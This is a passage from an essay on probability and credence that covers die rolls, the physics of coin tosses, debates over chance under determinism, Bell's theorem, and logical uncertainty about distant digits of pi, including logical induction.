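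Children also act as if they know more once the outcome is settled. In *Children's sensitivity to their own relative ignorance* (Robinson, Rowley and colleagues, 2006), children used mats to catch an object that would come through one of two doors. Before a random draw had settled which door, 87% put a mat under each. Once the object was behind a door, only 43% of five- and six-year-olds did so, and the rest used one mat. A child who thought both doors equally likely had no reason to leave one uncovered. This result looks more like a change in credence than anything in the adult experiments, although the children never stated a probability.

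### "Ninety percent sure" and "a ninety percent chance"

People also talk differently about settled and unsettled events. In *Variants of Uncertainty*, Kahneman and Tversky (1981) observed that people tend to experience uncertainty about the past as ignorance, especially if someone else knows the truth, but see uncertainty about the future as a property of the world. They suggested testing for the difference by asking whether it sounds right to speak of "the probability" or only of "my probability". It is natural to ask for the best estimate of the probability that a government will fall within a year, but odd to ask for one that the Nile is the world's largest river, because the answer is public knowledge and any doubt is the speaker's own. Spiegelhalter's switch from "the" to "your" probability after he has peeked at the coin follows the same pattern.

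The test doesn't always separate past from future. Kahneman and Tversky thought people could speak of "the probability" that Marlowe wrote Hamlet, because there is public but inconclusive evidence about it. Similarly, when a die has landed but nobody has seen it, everyone at the table has the same evidence, so "the probability is one in six" sounds natural.

Fox and Ülkümen (2011), in *Distinguishing Two Dimensions of Uncertainty*, distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which is missing knowledge of a fact, from aleatory uncertainty, which is unpredictable variation in what happens. In work with Bertram Malle, later published as *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty* (Ülkümen, Fox and Malle, 2016), they found that "I am 80% sure" tends to express epistemic uncertainty and "I think there is an 80% chance" aleatory uncertainty. Speakers completing the "sure" sentence gave more weight to the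 particular case, such as how strongly they remembered an episode, while those completing the "chance" sentence gave more weight to how often such things happen.

The distinction may also affect the numbers people give. Fox and Ülkümen cite a 1987 study by Ronis and Yates in which people expressed complete certainty over 15 times as often about general knowledge questions as about upcoming basketball games. Tannenbaum, Fox and Ülkümen (2017) argue that the kind of uncertainty people perceive influences how extreme their judgments are. But the questions in the 1987 study differed in subject as well as timing, and people do know some general knowledge for certain. Fox and Ülkümen also say that people who feel completely ignorant of a fact tend to divide their probability equally among the possibilities. For a covered die, that gives each face a probability of 1/6, the same as before the roll.

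### Is the preference irrational?

Rowley and colleagues call adults' preference for guessing before an imagined roll irrational, since the probability of being right is the same before and after. However, equal odds only mean that timing gives no financial reason to prefer either bet. Someone who finds guessing before the roll more fun, or guessing afterward more embarrassing, can choose on that basis without being mistaken about the die.

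The first group's greater confidence is harder to defend, because Rothbart and Snyder's two groups had the same evidence about the die. Differences in evidence can justify different levels of confidence in the same probability, as with the coin of unknown bias. Kahneman and Tversky note that most people are less confident in a probability of 0.5 for a thumb tack that has landed on its point in two of four tosses than for an ordinary coin.

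People can lose money by acting on this preference. Someone who buys a ticket before the roll and sells it for less while the die is covered loses money whichever face is up, like Paul with the bookmaker. She may consider the money well spent if she enjoyed making the prediction, but it didn't buy her better odds.

Heath and Tversky's subjects gave up money to bet on what they knew. When they were 75% confident in an answer, they chose to bet on it 70% of the time over a lottery with a 6% higher probability of winning. In the experiment with politics and football, students' bets on the subject they knew well would have won 60% of the time, compared with 69% for the lotteries, because the students overestimated their accuracy. These experiments tested the effect of knowledge rather than timing, so we can't infer from them what anyone would pay to guess before a roll. People may also give up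 a preference when they have to pay for it. Charness and Gneezy found in 2010 that 68% of people in an investment game chose to roll the die themselves when this was free, but only 9% did when they had to pay.

Preferences of this kind make it harder to infer credences from bets. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* (Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli, 2020) points out that the usual methods assume people care only about the money, and proposes a method that reduces the effect of a preference for control. Heath and Tversky's prices show how large the distortion can be. Their students' median price was $3 for a ticket that paid $15 if more than 70% of undergraduates at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, had campus housing, and $7 for a ticket that paid $15 if fewer did. Different students priced each ticket, but as credences the prices would be 0.20 and 0.47. These add up to 0.67,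 although they should add up to about 1 because one ticket or the other was practically certain to pay.

The same check would work for a covered die. Someone who offers only 15 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on a six might have a credence of 0.15 in a six, or might dislike betting on a die that has already been rolled. If they also offer 15 cents for a ticket on each of the other faces, they are offering a total of 90 cents for a certain dollar. The discount then comes from their dislike of betting after the roll, and their credence in a six may still be 1/6.

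## A coin toss whose outcome was fixed before the throw

Paul based his credence of 1/6 on the chance of a six just before he rolled the die. If determinism is true, that chance may never have been 1/6, because the result was as fixed before the roll as it is under the cup. He would then need another reason for that credence, both before and after the roll. Physicists have mostly studied the problem with coins, which are easier to analyze than dice.

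### How speed and spin fix the result

In 1986 the mathematician Joseph Keller analyzed an idealized toss. His coin has no thickness, turns end over end at a constant rate, meets no air resistance and lands without bouncing. If someone throws it upward at speed u, it returns to its starting height after 2u/g seconds, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Multiplying that time by the spin rate gives the number of turns. If that number is within a quarter turn of a whole number, the coin lands with its starting side up. Otherwise it lands with the other side up.

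Suppose someone throws a coin, heads up, at 2.45 meters a second, so that it spends half a second in the air. At 20 turns a second, it makes 10 turns and lands heads. At 21 turns a second, it makes 10.5 turns and lands tails. Throwing it 5% faster without changing the spin would also add half a turn. If the coin spins at 40 turns a second, a 2.5% increase in speed or spin is enough to change the result. Mahadevan and Yong, in *Probability, physics, and the coin toss*, plot Keller's result with speed on one axis and spin on the other. Curved bands of heads and tails alternate across the plot and get narrower as speed and spin increase.

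People can't control a coin toss this finely, but a machine can. The statistician Persi Diaconis had Harvard engineers build a mechanical coin flipper. According to Texas Public Radio's *the not so random coin toss* (2004), he found that a coin launched exactly the same way lands the same way.

Lewis raised the question of whether quantum randomness affects a coin toss enough to make the chance of heads 1/2 even if everything else about the toss is fixed. Gallow, in *A Subjectivist’s Guide to Deterministic Chance*, thinks the coin-tossing machine shows that it doesn't. The machine does show that such randomness has very little effect once the coin is in the air. It is weaker evidence about a human toss, because small random events in a person's nerves and muscles could change the launch.

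### The side that starts up

Keller analyzed a coin that turns perfectly end over end, but most people's coins also wobble. In 2007 Diaconis, Susan Holmes and Richard Montgomery showed that a wobbling coin is more likely to land with the same side up as at the start.

While the coin is in the air, an arrow sticking out of the side that starts facing up would circle around the direction of the coin's angular momentum, which stays fixed, and keep the same angle to it. If the angle is 90 degrees, the arrow points upward for half of each circle and downward for the other half. If the angle is smaller, the whole circle shifts toward the arrow's starting direction, so the starting side faces up more than half the time. At less than 45 degrees, the coin never turns over, although it may look as if it is flipping.

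For a vigorous toss that someone catches at an unpredictable moment, the probability that the coin lands the way it started equals the share of time that side spends facing up. Bayesian Spectacles' *Why a Flipped Coin Favors the Side It Started On* (2026) gives the formula for an angle ψ between 45 and 135 degrees:

P(same side) = 1/2 + (1/π) × arcsin(cot²ψ).

The chance that a tossed coin lands with the same side up as it started depends on the angle between its angular momentum and a line perpendicular to its face. The chance is 50% at 90 degrees, 50.2% at 85, 51.0% at 80 and 60.8% at 60. Diaconis and his colleagues filmed people's tosses with a high-speed camera to measure this angle, and the average predicted chance was about 51%.

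Such a small bias is hard to detect by counting. In an earlier test, Janet Larwood started 20,000 flips heads up and got 10,231 heads, while Priscilla Ku started 20,000 tails up and got 10,014 tails. Only Larwood's results suggested a bias. Su estimates in *Are Coins Fair?* that it takes about 250,000 flips to tell 51% from 50%. This estimate is cautious, since the standard error for that many flips is only a tenth of a percentage point.

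*Fair Coins Tend to Land on the Same Side They Started* (Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues, 2025) reports 350,757 flips by 48 people using 44 kinds of coin. Participants caught each coin in the hand and started the next flip from the side that had landed up. The coins landed on their starting side 178,079 times, or 50.8% (95% interval 50.6% to 50.9%), and landed heads 175,421 times, or 50.0%. Nearly all the participants were co-authors and may have known what the theory predicted, but they recorded their flips on video.

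In the 2023 preprint of *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started*, the share of flips that landed on the starting side ranged from 48.7% to 60.1% across individuals, with an estimated average of 51.0% after allowing for these differences. The bias shrank as people flipped more coins, perhaps because practice reduced the coin's wobble.

Someone who sees which side starts up can therefore have a credence slightly above 1/2 in that side. At a same-side rate of 50.8%, they would gain $16 on average from 1,000 even-money $1 bets on that side. Someone who doesn't see it and thinks heads and tails are equally likely to start up should still have a credence of 1/2 in heads.

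### Why different opinions about the throw give the same answer

Heads and tails come up almost equally often, which may seem surprising if speed and spin fix every result. The standard explanation, called the method of arbitrary functions, goes back to Henri Poincaré's work on roulette.

Suppose Keller's coin will be in the air for half a second, and two people disagree about how fast it will spin. One thinks every rate from 30 to 40 turns a second is equally likely. The other thinks higher rates are more likely, with a probability density that rises linearly from zero at 30 to its maximum at 40. The coin will make between 15 and 20 turns, and within this range, bands in which the starting side lands up alternate with bands in which it lands down. For both people, the "up" bands have a total probability of exactly 1/2. Other smooth distributions over the same range give values close to 1/2,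 because neighboring bands receive about the same probability.

The same method accounts for biases. For a wobbling coin, the bands where it lands on the starting side contain about 51 percent of the possible throws. For a loaded die, more than a sixth of the possible throws land on the favored face.

But the distribution can't be completely arbitrary. Someone who has measured the spin at between 31.6 and 32.4 turns a second knows that the coin will make between 15.8 and 16.2 turns, and so should be certain that the starting side will land up. To exclude such cases, the philosopher Michael Strevens requires the probability to be spread almost evenly within each small range of starting conditions. He also requires that, under the physics of the toss, about the same proportion of each range lead to a given outcome.

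Some mathematicians avoid the problem by taking a limit. Keller proved that his coin becomes exactly fair as its speed and spin go to infinity, for any smooth initial distribution. Gallow doubts that such results explain much about real frequencies, since real speeds are low. He adds that a roulette wheel spinning near the speed of light would have no winning pocket, because it would set off a thermonuclear reaction with the surrounding air.

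Paul can use this method even if the chance of a six was always 0 or 1. He has no evidence that favors one precise combination of speed and spin over a nearly identical one, and tiny differences between throws change which face lands up. If he spreads his credence smoothly over the possible throws, his credence in a six should be about 1/6, before the roll or after it. He doesn't have to work through the physics, because the record of past rolls supports the same number.

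However, the method only turns a distribution over throws into a distribution over results. Paul's credences can supply the distribution over throws. Philosophers disagree about whether anything in the world can supply it too. If something can, the 1/6 would also be a chance.

### The case that only trivial chances remain

In a postscript to his paper on chance, Lewis considered whether a coin in a deterministic world could have a 50% chance of heads, and answered that "it can't be done." Handfield and Wilson (2013), in *Chance and Context*, trace this answer to his view that all information about the past is admissible evidence, however detailed. In a deterministic world, the complete history up to the toss and the laws together entail the result, so a reasonable person who conditionalized on both would have a credence of 0 or 1 in heads. Since Lewis identified the chance with that credence,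 the chance must be 0 or 1 too.

Karl Popper reached the same conclusion from a different theory, in which chance measures how strongly a situation tends to produce a result. If a law guarantees that this toss will produce heads, the tendency is at full strength, so the chance is 1. Popper also thought that the success of statistical mechanics, the probabilistic theory of heat, showed that the laws of physics are not deterministic. Loewer (2001) replies in *Determinism and Chance* that deterministic laws could produce all the melting ice and spreading gas that people have observed, if the universe started in a suitable state.

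Jonathan Schaffer argued in 2007 that if the past and the laws already entail that a coin will land heads, it has no chance of landing tails. His reason was that an outcome has some chance of happening only if it is possible in the actual circumstances, and here tails is not. Defenders of deterministic chance reply that both results are compatible with the laws and a less detailed description of the past, such as "someone flipped a coin with their thumb."

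Eagle (2019), in *Chance, Determinism, and Unsettledness*, considers this dispute deadlocked, because each side chooses the sense of "possible" that suits its conclusion. He offers an argument that avoids the word:

1. If a result has a chance strictly between 0 and 1, it is not yet settled.
2. In a deterministic world, the past and the laws settle every future result.
3. So no future result in a deterministic world has a chance strictly between 0 and 1.

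The reply about less detailed descriptions is weaker here, because leaving the coin's speed out of a description may hide the fact that the result is settled but doesn't make it unsettled. Eagle thinks that most defenders of deterministic chance should reject the second premise instead. They can do so if they regard laws as summaries of everything that ever happens. The laws would then depend partly on the future, so the laws and their consequences might not be settled yet. Rejecting the second premise is a lot to give up, since Eagle finds it "about as plausible as anything in philosophy."

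Giving up deterministic chance also creates problems. Scientists don't know whether determinism is true. Handfield and Wilson point out that, on Lewis's view, a gambler would need good reason to think it false before asserting that a coin has a 1/2 chance of heads. Chances also seem to depend on physical facts that people may not know. Gallow observes that a casino accused of using a loaded die could hardly defend itself by saying that nobody knew about the load.

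Part of the disagreement may be verbal. Gallow allows that someone who gives heads a chance of 0 or 1 might accept everything he says about coins but use the term "epistemic probability." They would still have to say whether that probability comes from the world or from people's ignorance.

### Chances from the best summary of the world

Lewis rejected deterministic chance, but Loewer defends it using Lewis's theory of laws. According to this theory, the laws of nature belong to the true description of the world that best combines simplicity with information.

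Probabilities can improve a description of what happened. A complete list of the results of a million coin tosses would be informative but very long. Saying that the tosses are independent, each with a probability of 1/2 of landing heads, is short and fits the results well if about half are heads. Lewis measured fit by the probability that a description assigns to what actually happened. If three of six tosses land heads, a description that gives heads a probability of 1/2 assigns the actual sequence a probability of 1/64, while one that gives heads 0.9 assigns it only about 1/1,372.

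Loewer applies the idea to the beginning of the universe. Following the philosopher David Albert, he combines three postulates: deterministic laws of motion, a highly ordered initial state, and a uniform probability distribution over the exact arrangements of particles compatible with that state. Together they are simple and highly informative. They imply, for example, that ice in warm water is overwhelmingly likely to melt. If they form the best summary of the world, the probability distribution is itself a law. Conditionalizing it on the visible circumstances of a toss then gives a chance of heads of about 1/2, even though the exact initial state fixed the result. Lewis ruled this out because he assumed that laws of chance must describe how the history up to a time leads to what follows, but Loewer sees no need for that restriction.

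Such a chance may depend too much on the facts it is supposed to explain. If the best summary contains a probability of 1/2 partly because about half of all tosses land heads, it is hard to see how that probability could explain why they do. Loewer acknowledges a related worry, that a pattern repeated throughout the universe seems to need an explanation rather than to provide one. He suggests that the worry might ease somewhat if the probability distribution fit the laws of motion especially well. Other critics think that laws govern or generate events rather than summarize them, an idea Loewer regards as left over from the theological origins of the concept of a law of nature.

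In Hoefer's version, the actual pattern of coin flips supports a chance for coin flips, and the pattern of die rolls supports a chance for die rolls, without a probability distribution over the initial state of the universe. Handfield and Wilson object that the chance is then not intrinsic to the coin and how someone flips it, since it depends on what happens elsewhere. They also think Hoefer faces a version of the single-case problem. If someone makes an oddly shaped die, rolls it once and destroys it, there may be too little of a pattern to give its faces any chances between 0 and 1.

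### Chances relative to available evidence

Handfield and Wilson build on Meacham's proposal that a chance is relative to a proposition. For them, the proposition combines the true theory of chance with a body of evidence, and the same result can have different chances relative to different bodies of evidence.

A person's situation determines which chance they are talking about. The chance is relative to evidence that includes, roughly, whatever people in that situation could know. When a poker broadcast shows each player's chance of winning, the number is relative to the visible cards. The order of the deck has already fixed the winner, but nobody at the table can know that order.

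On this view, a coin toss has at least three chances of heads. Relative to the fact that someone flipped an ordinary coin, the chance is 1/2. If the evidence also includes that heads started up, the chance is about 0.51, and if it includes the exact speed, spin and wobble, the chance is 0 or 1. Someone who knows a chance based on more detailed evidence should use it and ignore the less detailed ones. The chances are consistent with each other, because updating a less detailed chance on the extra evidence gives the more detailed one. Averaging the chances of heads for a heads-up start (0.51) and a tails-up start (0.49) gives 1/2 again.

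This explains how a gambler and a physicist can both be right about the same toss. But the account assumes that a true theory of chance supplies a value for each relevant body of evidence. Handfield and Wilson accept that this is a substantial assumption, and they find support for it in particular sciences, such as statistical mechanics.

A further difficulty concerns what people "could" know. If a spectator has a high-speed camera in her bag, she could measure the spin, just as Eagle's poker player could seize the deck. The chance of heads would then seem to depend on whether anyone in the conversation takes the camera into account. Handfield and Wilson accept this, since the meaning of "could" varies with context in the same way. Schaffer would call the result a kind of epistemic probability, informed by science but distinct from chance. Eagle's argument supports him, since taking out the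 camera doesn't determine how the coin will land, which was already settled if determinism is true.

### Credences combined with physics

The statistician Leonard Savage suggested basing the initial distribution on people's opinions. People with very different opinions about the speed of a roulette wheel will have nearly the same credence in black, provided none of them has a very precise opinion. The "chance" of black is then the value they agree on. But some people have precise opinions about the speed, and many have no opinion about it or don't know how it affects the result.

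Wayne Myrvold's 2012 account deals with these problems by combining reasonable credences with correct physics. As Gallow describes it, the relevant credences are those a reasonable person would have about the wheel's speed if they knew the physics and had thought about the question. Someone with no good evidence about the speed could not reasonably concentrate their credence on exactly the narrow ranges that lead to black. Given the physics, any reasonable distribution over speeds then yields a probability of nearly 1/2 for black.

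Gallow objects that a person may have good evidence about the result. Suppose a normally reliable friend says the wheel will stop on black. It is then reasonable to have more credence in the speeds that lead to black, even if the friend is mistaken. On Myrvold's account as it stands, the chance of black should rise, even though the friend's remark has no effect on the wheel.

Gallow therefore uses the credences that would be reasonable before any evidence. On his account, the chance of heads is the total of this initial credence, given the correct physics, in the throws that would land heads under that physics. He requires only that these credences not differ sharply between almost identical possibilities, such as spins of 32 and 32.01 turns a second. This is weaker than the principle of indifference, which would require a uniform distribution. With a few assumptions about rationality, he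 can then derive a version of Lewis's Principal Principle. This would explain why chance should guide belief, which accuracy arguments for the principle assumed.

The account allows one event to have more than one chance. In Gallow's example, a slot machine calculates each result from a starting number. Its owners chose six possible starting numbers and rolled a die to pick one, and only the third would make the machine pay out on its 300th pull. A smooth distribution over all possible starting numbers gives that payout a chance of about 1/1,000. A smooth distribution over the ways of rolling the die gives it a chance of 1/6. Someone who knows the whole story should have a credence of 1/6 and expect about 1,000 payouts on the 300th pull from 6,000 such machines.

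Gallow can explain why 1/6 is the better guide for someone who has seen the list of six numbers. The list is evidence about the starting number, so it is inadmissible relative to the first calculation, and the chance from that calculation no longer constrains the person's credence. The second calculation already takes the list into account.

The account requires facts about which initial credences are reasonable. A subjectivist who follows de Finetti will say that a sharply uneven distribution is unusual but not irrational, in which case there is no single chance to calculate. Gallow takes it as a starting point for epistemology that such a distribution is irrational, though he offers the weaker rule as a possible justification. He also holds that his chances can explain long-run frequencies. It is not obvious how they could do so alone, because a standard for reasonable belief does not affect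 how people throw coins.

### The view that only credence exists

De Finetti would drop the search for deterministic chance. He declared that probability does not exist, meaning that it exists only as people's degrees of belief. The physicist Edwin Jaynes called the mistake of treating one's own uncertainty as a property of things the "mind projection fallacy". Eliezer Yudkowsky borrows the phrase in *Probability is in the Mind*, the essay with the robot that predicts coin flips. On this view, a person who calls a coin toss random is describing their own knowledge of the toss rather than a physical property of the coin, such as its speed, spin or wobble.

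De Finetti showed that people can learn from experience without the idea of an unknown chance. Suppose someone has these credences about two tosses of a coin: 0.29 in two heads, 0.29 in two tails, and 0.21 in each of the mixed sequences. Their credence in heads on the first toss is 0.50. If it lands heads, their credence in heads on the second is 0.29/0.50, or 0.58. That is the value calculated earlier for the coin of unknown bias, yet none of these credences is about a bias. De Finetti proved more generally that, for tosses that could continue forever, anyone whose credence in any sequence of a given length depends only on the number of heads, and not on their order, will bet and learn as if they were averaging over possible values of an unknown chance.

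This explains why people come to expect stable frequencies, but not why the frequencies are stable. The 350,757 flips produced only about 43 more heads than exactly half, and no one's credences caused that result. Loewer makes the same point about ice in warm water, asking what anyone's ignorance of its exact state could have to do with its melting.

He has another objection to Jaynes, who thought that logic determines which credences a person with given information should have. If the right credences come from spreading probability evenly over unknown possibilities, they would be the same in a world where heat regularly flowed from cold things to hot ones. People there would have to keep regarding everything around them as overwhelmingly unlikely. Jaynes could reply that they should revise their assumptions about physics, but then the choice of probabilities would depend on the facts rather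 than on the rule for dealing with ignorance.

A better reply for the credence-only view appeals to the physics of the toss. Participants in the experiment threw coins at many slightly different speeds and spins, and under the laws of motion about half of those throws landed heads. This explanation uses only the actual throws and the laws, so it needs neither chances nor credences. It also covers the participant whose coins landed on their starting side 60.1% of the time. If the theory is right, that person's coins were already wobbling more than most before anyone counted the results.

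One can still ask why the throws were spread so evenly over the narrow bands. The causes go back through people's muscles, and whatever affected them, to the early state of the universe. A defender of credence alone has to accept that this state just happened to lead to such throws. Loewer would say that such a state was probable according to a law, but on his theory the law is part of a summary of what happened, so his explanation has less of an advantage than it first seems to. The stable frequencies count strongly against the idea that probabilities in physics are merely measures of someone's ignorance, but only weakly against the idea that the world contains only particular events and people's credences about them.

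### Einstein's boxes and Bell's theorem

When we assign a probability to the coin toss, the fact we don't know is the coin's exact motion. With quantum measurements, there may be no such unknown fact. In a thought experiment based on an example of Einstein's, someone traps a particle in a box, divides the box in two without looking, and carries the halves far apart. According to quantum theory, the probability of finding the particle in each half is 1/2.

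Suppose someone opens the left box and finds the particle. Einstein thought it must have been there already, since opening one box could not affect a distant one. He concluded that the quantum description was incomplete and that the particle was like a die under a cup. On the standard view, the particle had no definite location until someone looked.

Both views predict the same results when the boxes are opened. In 1964 the physicist John Bell found a case in which their predictions differ. Two separated experimenters each receive one particle from a pair and choose at random between two measurements. They then check whether their results match a target that depends on their choices. If each particle's results depend only on nearby conditions and on what the pair carried from their common source, the results can match the target at most 75% of the time on average. Quantum theory predicts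 up to about 85%, and experiments have exceeded the 75% limit.

Bell's theorem therefore rules out local explanations of this kind, provided the experimenters' choices are independent of the particles' prior states. It does not rule out determinism. In Bohmian mechanics, the particle is always in one box and moves according to deterministic laws, but distant events can affect each other instantly. The many-worlds interpretation is also deterministic, and both results occur, each in a different branch. In theories with a genuine collapse, the result is a matter of chance.

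If Bohmian mechanics is true, Einstein was right that the particle was in the left box before anyone looked. But Loewer notes that the theory limits how much anyone can learn about a particle's position. Studying a coin's throw more carefully could improve a prediction of how it lands, but studying how the boxes were prepared could not improve on a probability of 1/2 that the particle is in the left one.

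## An uncomputed digit of pi

Unlike the result of Paul's die roll, which a harder throw could have changed, the digits of pi could not have been different. Yee's *y-cruncher*, the website of the program used for recent record computations, listed the record as 314 trillion digits in late October 2026. StorageReview set that record in November 2025. The quadrillionth digit after the decimal point is more than three times as far out, and a credence of 1/10 that it is a seven seems right. But no roll preceded the digit, so Paul cannot base his credence on an earlier chance, as he could with the die.

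A credence of 1/10 in seven could come from the principle of indifference, since there are ten possible digits and Paul's evidence favors none of them. It could also come from the digits people have already computed. Among the first million after the decimal point, 99,800 are sevens. That is 200 short of a tenth, and the count in a million independent random draws would typically differ from a tenth by about 300. The computed digits are better support than indifference, because a large bias toward or against sevens would have shown up in them. But they support 1/10 only if the distant digits resemble the known ones. Even a proof that sevens make up a tenth of all the digits in the long run would not show what any particular digit is.

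### Logical omniscience

The rule that every logical truth has probability 1 still constrains the probability that this digit is a seven, even though that claim depends on the axioms of arithmetic and so isn't a truth of pure logic. Let A be the axioms needed to calculate the digit, and let S be the statement that the digit is a seven.

1. If S is true, A entails S, so "if A, then S" is a logical truth and has probability 1.
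2. The probability of S is then at least as high as the probability of A.
3. Paul is certain of A, so his credence in S must be 1.

If S is false, the same reasoning gives it a credence of 0. Anyone who obeys the axioms must be certain of everything that follows from what they are certain of, however long the derivation. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates it with the 87,653rd digit of pi. If that digit is a seven, anyone who obeys the axioms must be at least as sure of that as of 1 + 1 = 2.

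The axioms also prevent Paul from learning by calculation. If he proves a theorem T and conditionalizes on it, his new credence in S is P(S and T) / P(T). This equals P(S), his old credence, because T already had probability 1. But if he found a shortcut that proved the digit was odd, his credence in a seven should rise from 1/10 to 1/5, just as hearing "even" raised the credence in a six from 1/6 to 1/3.

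In practice Paul would need a computer to find the digit, which reintroduces ordinary uncertainty about the world. Computers make mistakes, so he should be slightly less than certain even of a digit he reads from a printout. Yee reports that StorageReview's first two attempts at an uninterrupted run had hardware and software problems, although both finished with correct digits. He lists a computation as a record only after someone verifies it with a different formula.

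### A bookmaker who can compute

Suppose Paul considers $1 a fair price for a ticket that pays $10 if the digit is a seven. A bookmaker who has computed the digit knows whether to buy or sell at that price. If it is a seven, she buys the ticket from him and he loses $9. If it isn't, she sells him the ticket and he loses $1.

Naomi could do the same to her friend after looking at a die, and nobody would call him incoherent for losing. The usual reason for treating the cases differently is that her friend would have won if the die had landed another way, whereas Paul loses in every logically possible situation. Paul's loss therefore counts as the kind of sure loss that Ramsey and de Finetti used to argue that credences must obey the axioms. The accuracy argument has the same problem, because only one value of the digit is logically possible. In every logically possible case, then, being certain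 of that value is more accurate than giving it a credence of 1/10.

Both arguments show that someone who knew the digit would do better than Paul, but he can't use them to work out which digit to be certain of. If he picks one at random and becomes certain of it, his total Brier penalty over the ten digits is 0 when he is right and 2 when he is wrong, for an average of 1.8. If he has a credence of 1/10 in each digit, his penalty is 0.9 whatever the digit is.

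The bookmaker's advantage comes from computing power, and it took her months of server time. The statistician Leonard Savage used the same example in 1967 to raise a difficulty for the theory of personal probability. To comply fully with the theory, someone who has to risk money on a remote digit of pi would need to compute it, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking. He suspected that the attempt would lead to paradox but couldn't prove it.

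Some philosophers, including David Christensen, defend logical omniscience as an ideal that real people can only approximate. On this view, a perfect reasoner would know the digit, but Paul is not to blame for not knowing it. I find this hard to fault as a description of a perfect reasoner, but it doesn't help us compare imperfect ones. Suppose Paul's credence that the digit is a seven is 0.1, and the gambler's is 0.9 on a hunch. If the digit is a seven, the gambler's credence is closer to the perfect reasoner's, even though he reasoned worse than Paul.

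### Hacking's personal possibilities

In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed replacing logical possibility in the theory with personal possibility. Roughly, a statement is possible for a person if they don't know that it is false. Under the revised axioms, a person has to be certain of a logical truth only if they know it is true, and has to add their credences in two statements only if they know the statements can't both be true.

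The betting argument changes too, and now shows that Paul is irrational only if he would accept a set of bets that loses money in every situation that is possible for him. Ten values of the digit are possible for him, and he would make money on his ticket in at least one of them, so his credence of 1/10 passes. The test still rules out some credences. If his credences in the ten digits added up to only 0.9, he would sell a $10 ticket on each for a total of $9 and then owe $10 on one of them. He knows that exactly one ticket will win, so he could foresee the loss. Calculation also removes possibilities, as it should.

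One objection is that this is too lenient on people who don't think. Someone who has never checked whether 91 is prime can have a credence of 0.9 that it is, although it takes only a few seconds to find that 91 is 7 × 13. Hacking's defenders can reply that the person's fault is in not checking, and that the credence fits what they knew. But a theory of rational credence should probably address how much checking is enough.

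Garrabrant and colleagues object instead that proposals like Hacking's relax the axioms until someone has proved an implication, but don't determine what credence to have before then. For example, credences of 0.9 in a seven and 1/90 in each other digit add up to 1 and pass Hacking's test. The ordinary axioms don't determine what credences to have about the die either.

### Gaifman's limited reasoners

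In a 2004 paper on reasoning with limited resources, Haim Gaifman let a person's credences cover only a limited collection of statements. The person has to respect only the logical relations they can deduce with their limited means. Within the collection, the credences obey the usual probability axioms. When the person considers more statements or calculates further, the collection grows, and the credences may have to change.

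Suppose someone asks you whether a particular 100-digit number is prime. About one in 230 numbers near that size is prime, so before examining the digits you might have a credence of 1/230. Then you see that the last digit is 7, so neither 2 nor 5 divides the number. Only four numbers in ten pass this test, but every large prime does, so your credence rises to about 1/92. You add up the digits and find that 3 doesn't divide it either, which raises your credence to about 1/61. A computer could test the number almost at once, and the result would move your credence to 0 or 1. You have observed nothing new about the world since you first saw the number, and each credence fits the work you had done by then.

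Gaifman emphasized that credences of this kind shift with context. That seems right, but it means they depend on which patterns a person happens to look for. Someone who never thinks to add up the digits keeps a credence of 1/92. A fuller theory would explain which patterns a good reasoner should eventually notice.

### A market in mathematical statements

Garrabrant and colleagues propose that a good reasoner should eventually notice every pattern that an efficient program could use to make money by trading. Their theory, logical induction, describes a market in every statement of a formal language. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, and its price is the reasoner's credence in the statement. A slow theorem-prover publishes more theorems each day.

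The traders are computer programs that must run in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps a trader takes on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Most statements are still undecided on any given day, so a trader's holdings have no single value. Instead, they have a value under each assignment of "true" and "false" that fits the theorems published so far, according to the logic of "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the market if its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount but its possible gains have no upper limit. A logical inductor is any sequence of prices that no polynomial-time trader exploits.

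This weakens the traditional rule against sure losses. A bookmaker who spends months computing one digit and takes $9 from Paul hasn't exploited him in this sense, because she hasn't found an efficient way to keep winning.

To see how the rule leads to 1/10, suppose that on each day n the market prices a share in "digit number 10ⁿ of pi is a seven". Suppose also that about a tenth of these digits are sevens and that no efficient trader can predict which. If the price stayed at 20 cents, a simple trader could keep selling shares for 20 cents each and owe $1 on about one in ten, gaining 10 cents a share on average. By keeping its bets small and waiting for the theorem-prover to settle old ones before making more, it could limit its losses while its gains grew without bound. A buyer could do the same if the price stayed at 5 cents, so the price has to approach 10 cents.

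The positions have to be far apart because a program can compute digit number n in polynomial time. If the market covered the first digit, then the second and so on, a trader could compute the answers and drive the prices to $0 or $1. On this account, 1/10 is the price at which no efficient method of prediction can make a lasting profit, and the account does not assume that the digit's value was ever a matter of chance.

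Such prices exist, and a computer can calculate them. For any one trader, there are prices at which it makes no trades. The algorithm combines the traders into one "supertrader", includes more of them each day, and sets prices at which the supertrader makes no trades. Garrabrant and colleagues designed the algorithm to be computable and impossible to exploit in practice, which are two of 17 conditions that people had proposed for good reasoning about logic. They proved that ten of the others follow from these two. For example, the algorithm's credences become consistent in the limit, and it learns to trust its future credences more than its present ones.

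The market also handles statements that no proof will settle. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) notes that if shares paid out only when someone proved a statement, their prices would measure provability. In logical induction, a share in a statement plus a share in its negation is worth $1 under every truth assignment, even if neither ever pays out. A trader who could keep buying the pair for 90 cents would gain without limit, so the sum of the two prices must approach $1.

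### What logical induction leaves out

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical." To track a trader's worst possible result, it has to check every assignment of true and false that simple logic allows, and 100 independent undecided statements have 2¹⁰⁰ assignments, more than 10³⁰. Its good properties hold only in the limit, or after a time for which the known bounds are poor. It also includes no method for deciding what is worth thinking about, which was half of Savage's problem.

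A more basic problem for Paul is that the criterion places no limit on any one price. If you change a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days, however wildly, it remains a logical inductor. It could therefore assign a credence of 0.9 to the quadrillionth digit being a seven for the next thousand years, so long as it did better later. Von Mises had the same difficulty with the probability of one person's death. To get a credence of 1/10 now, Paul has to add that he should price this digit as the market would after long experience with similar digits. I think he should, but that requires a further judgment about which digits are similar, which the criterion doesn't provide.

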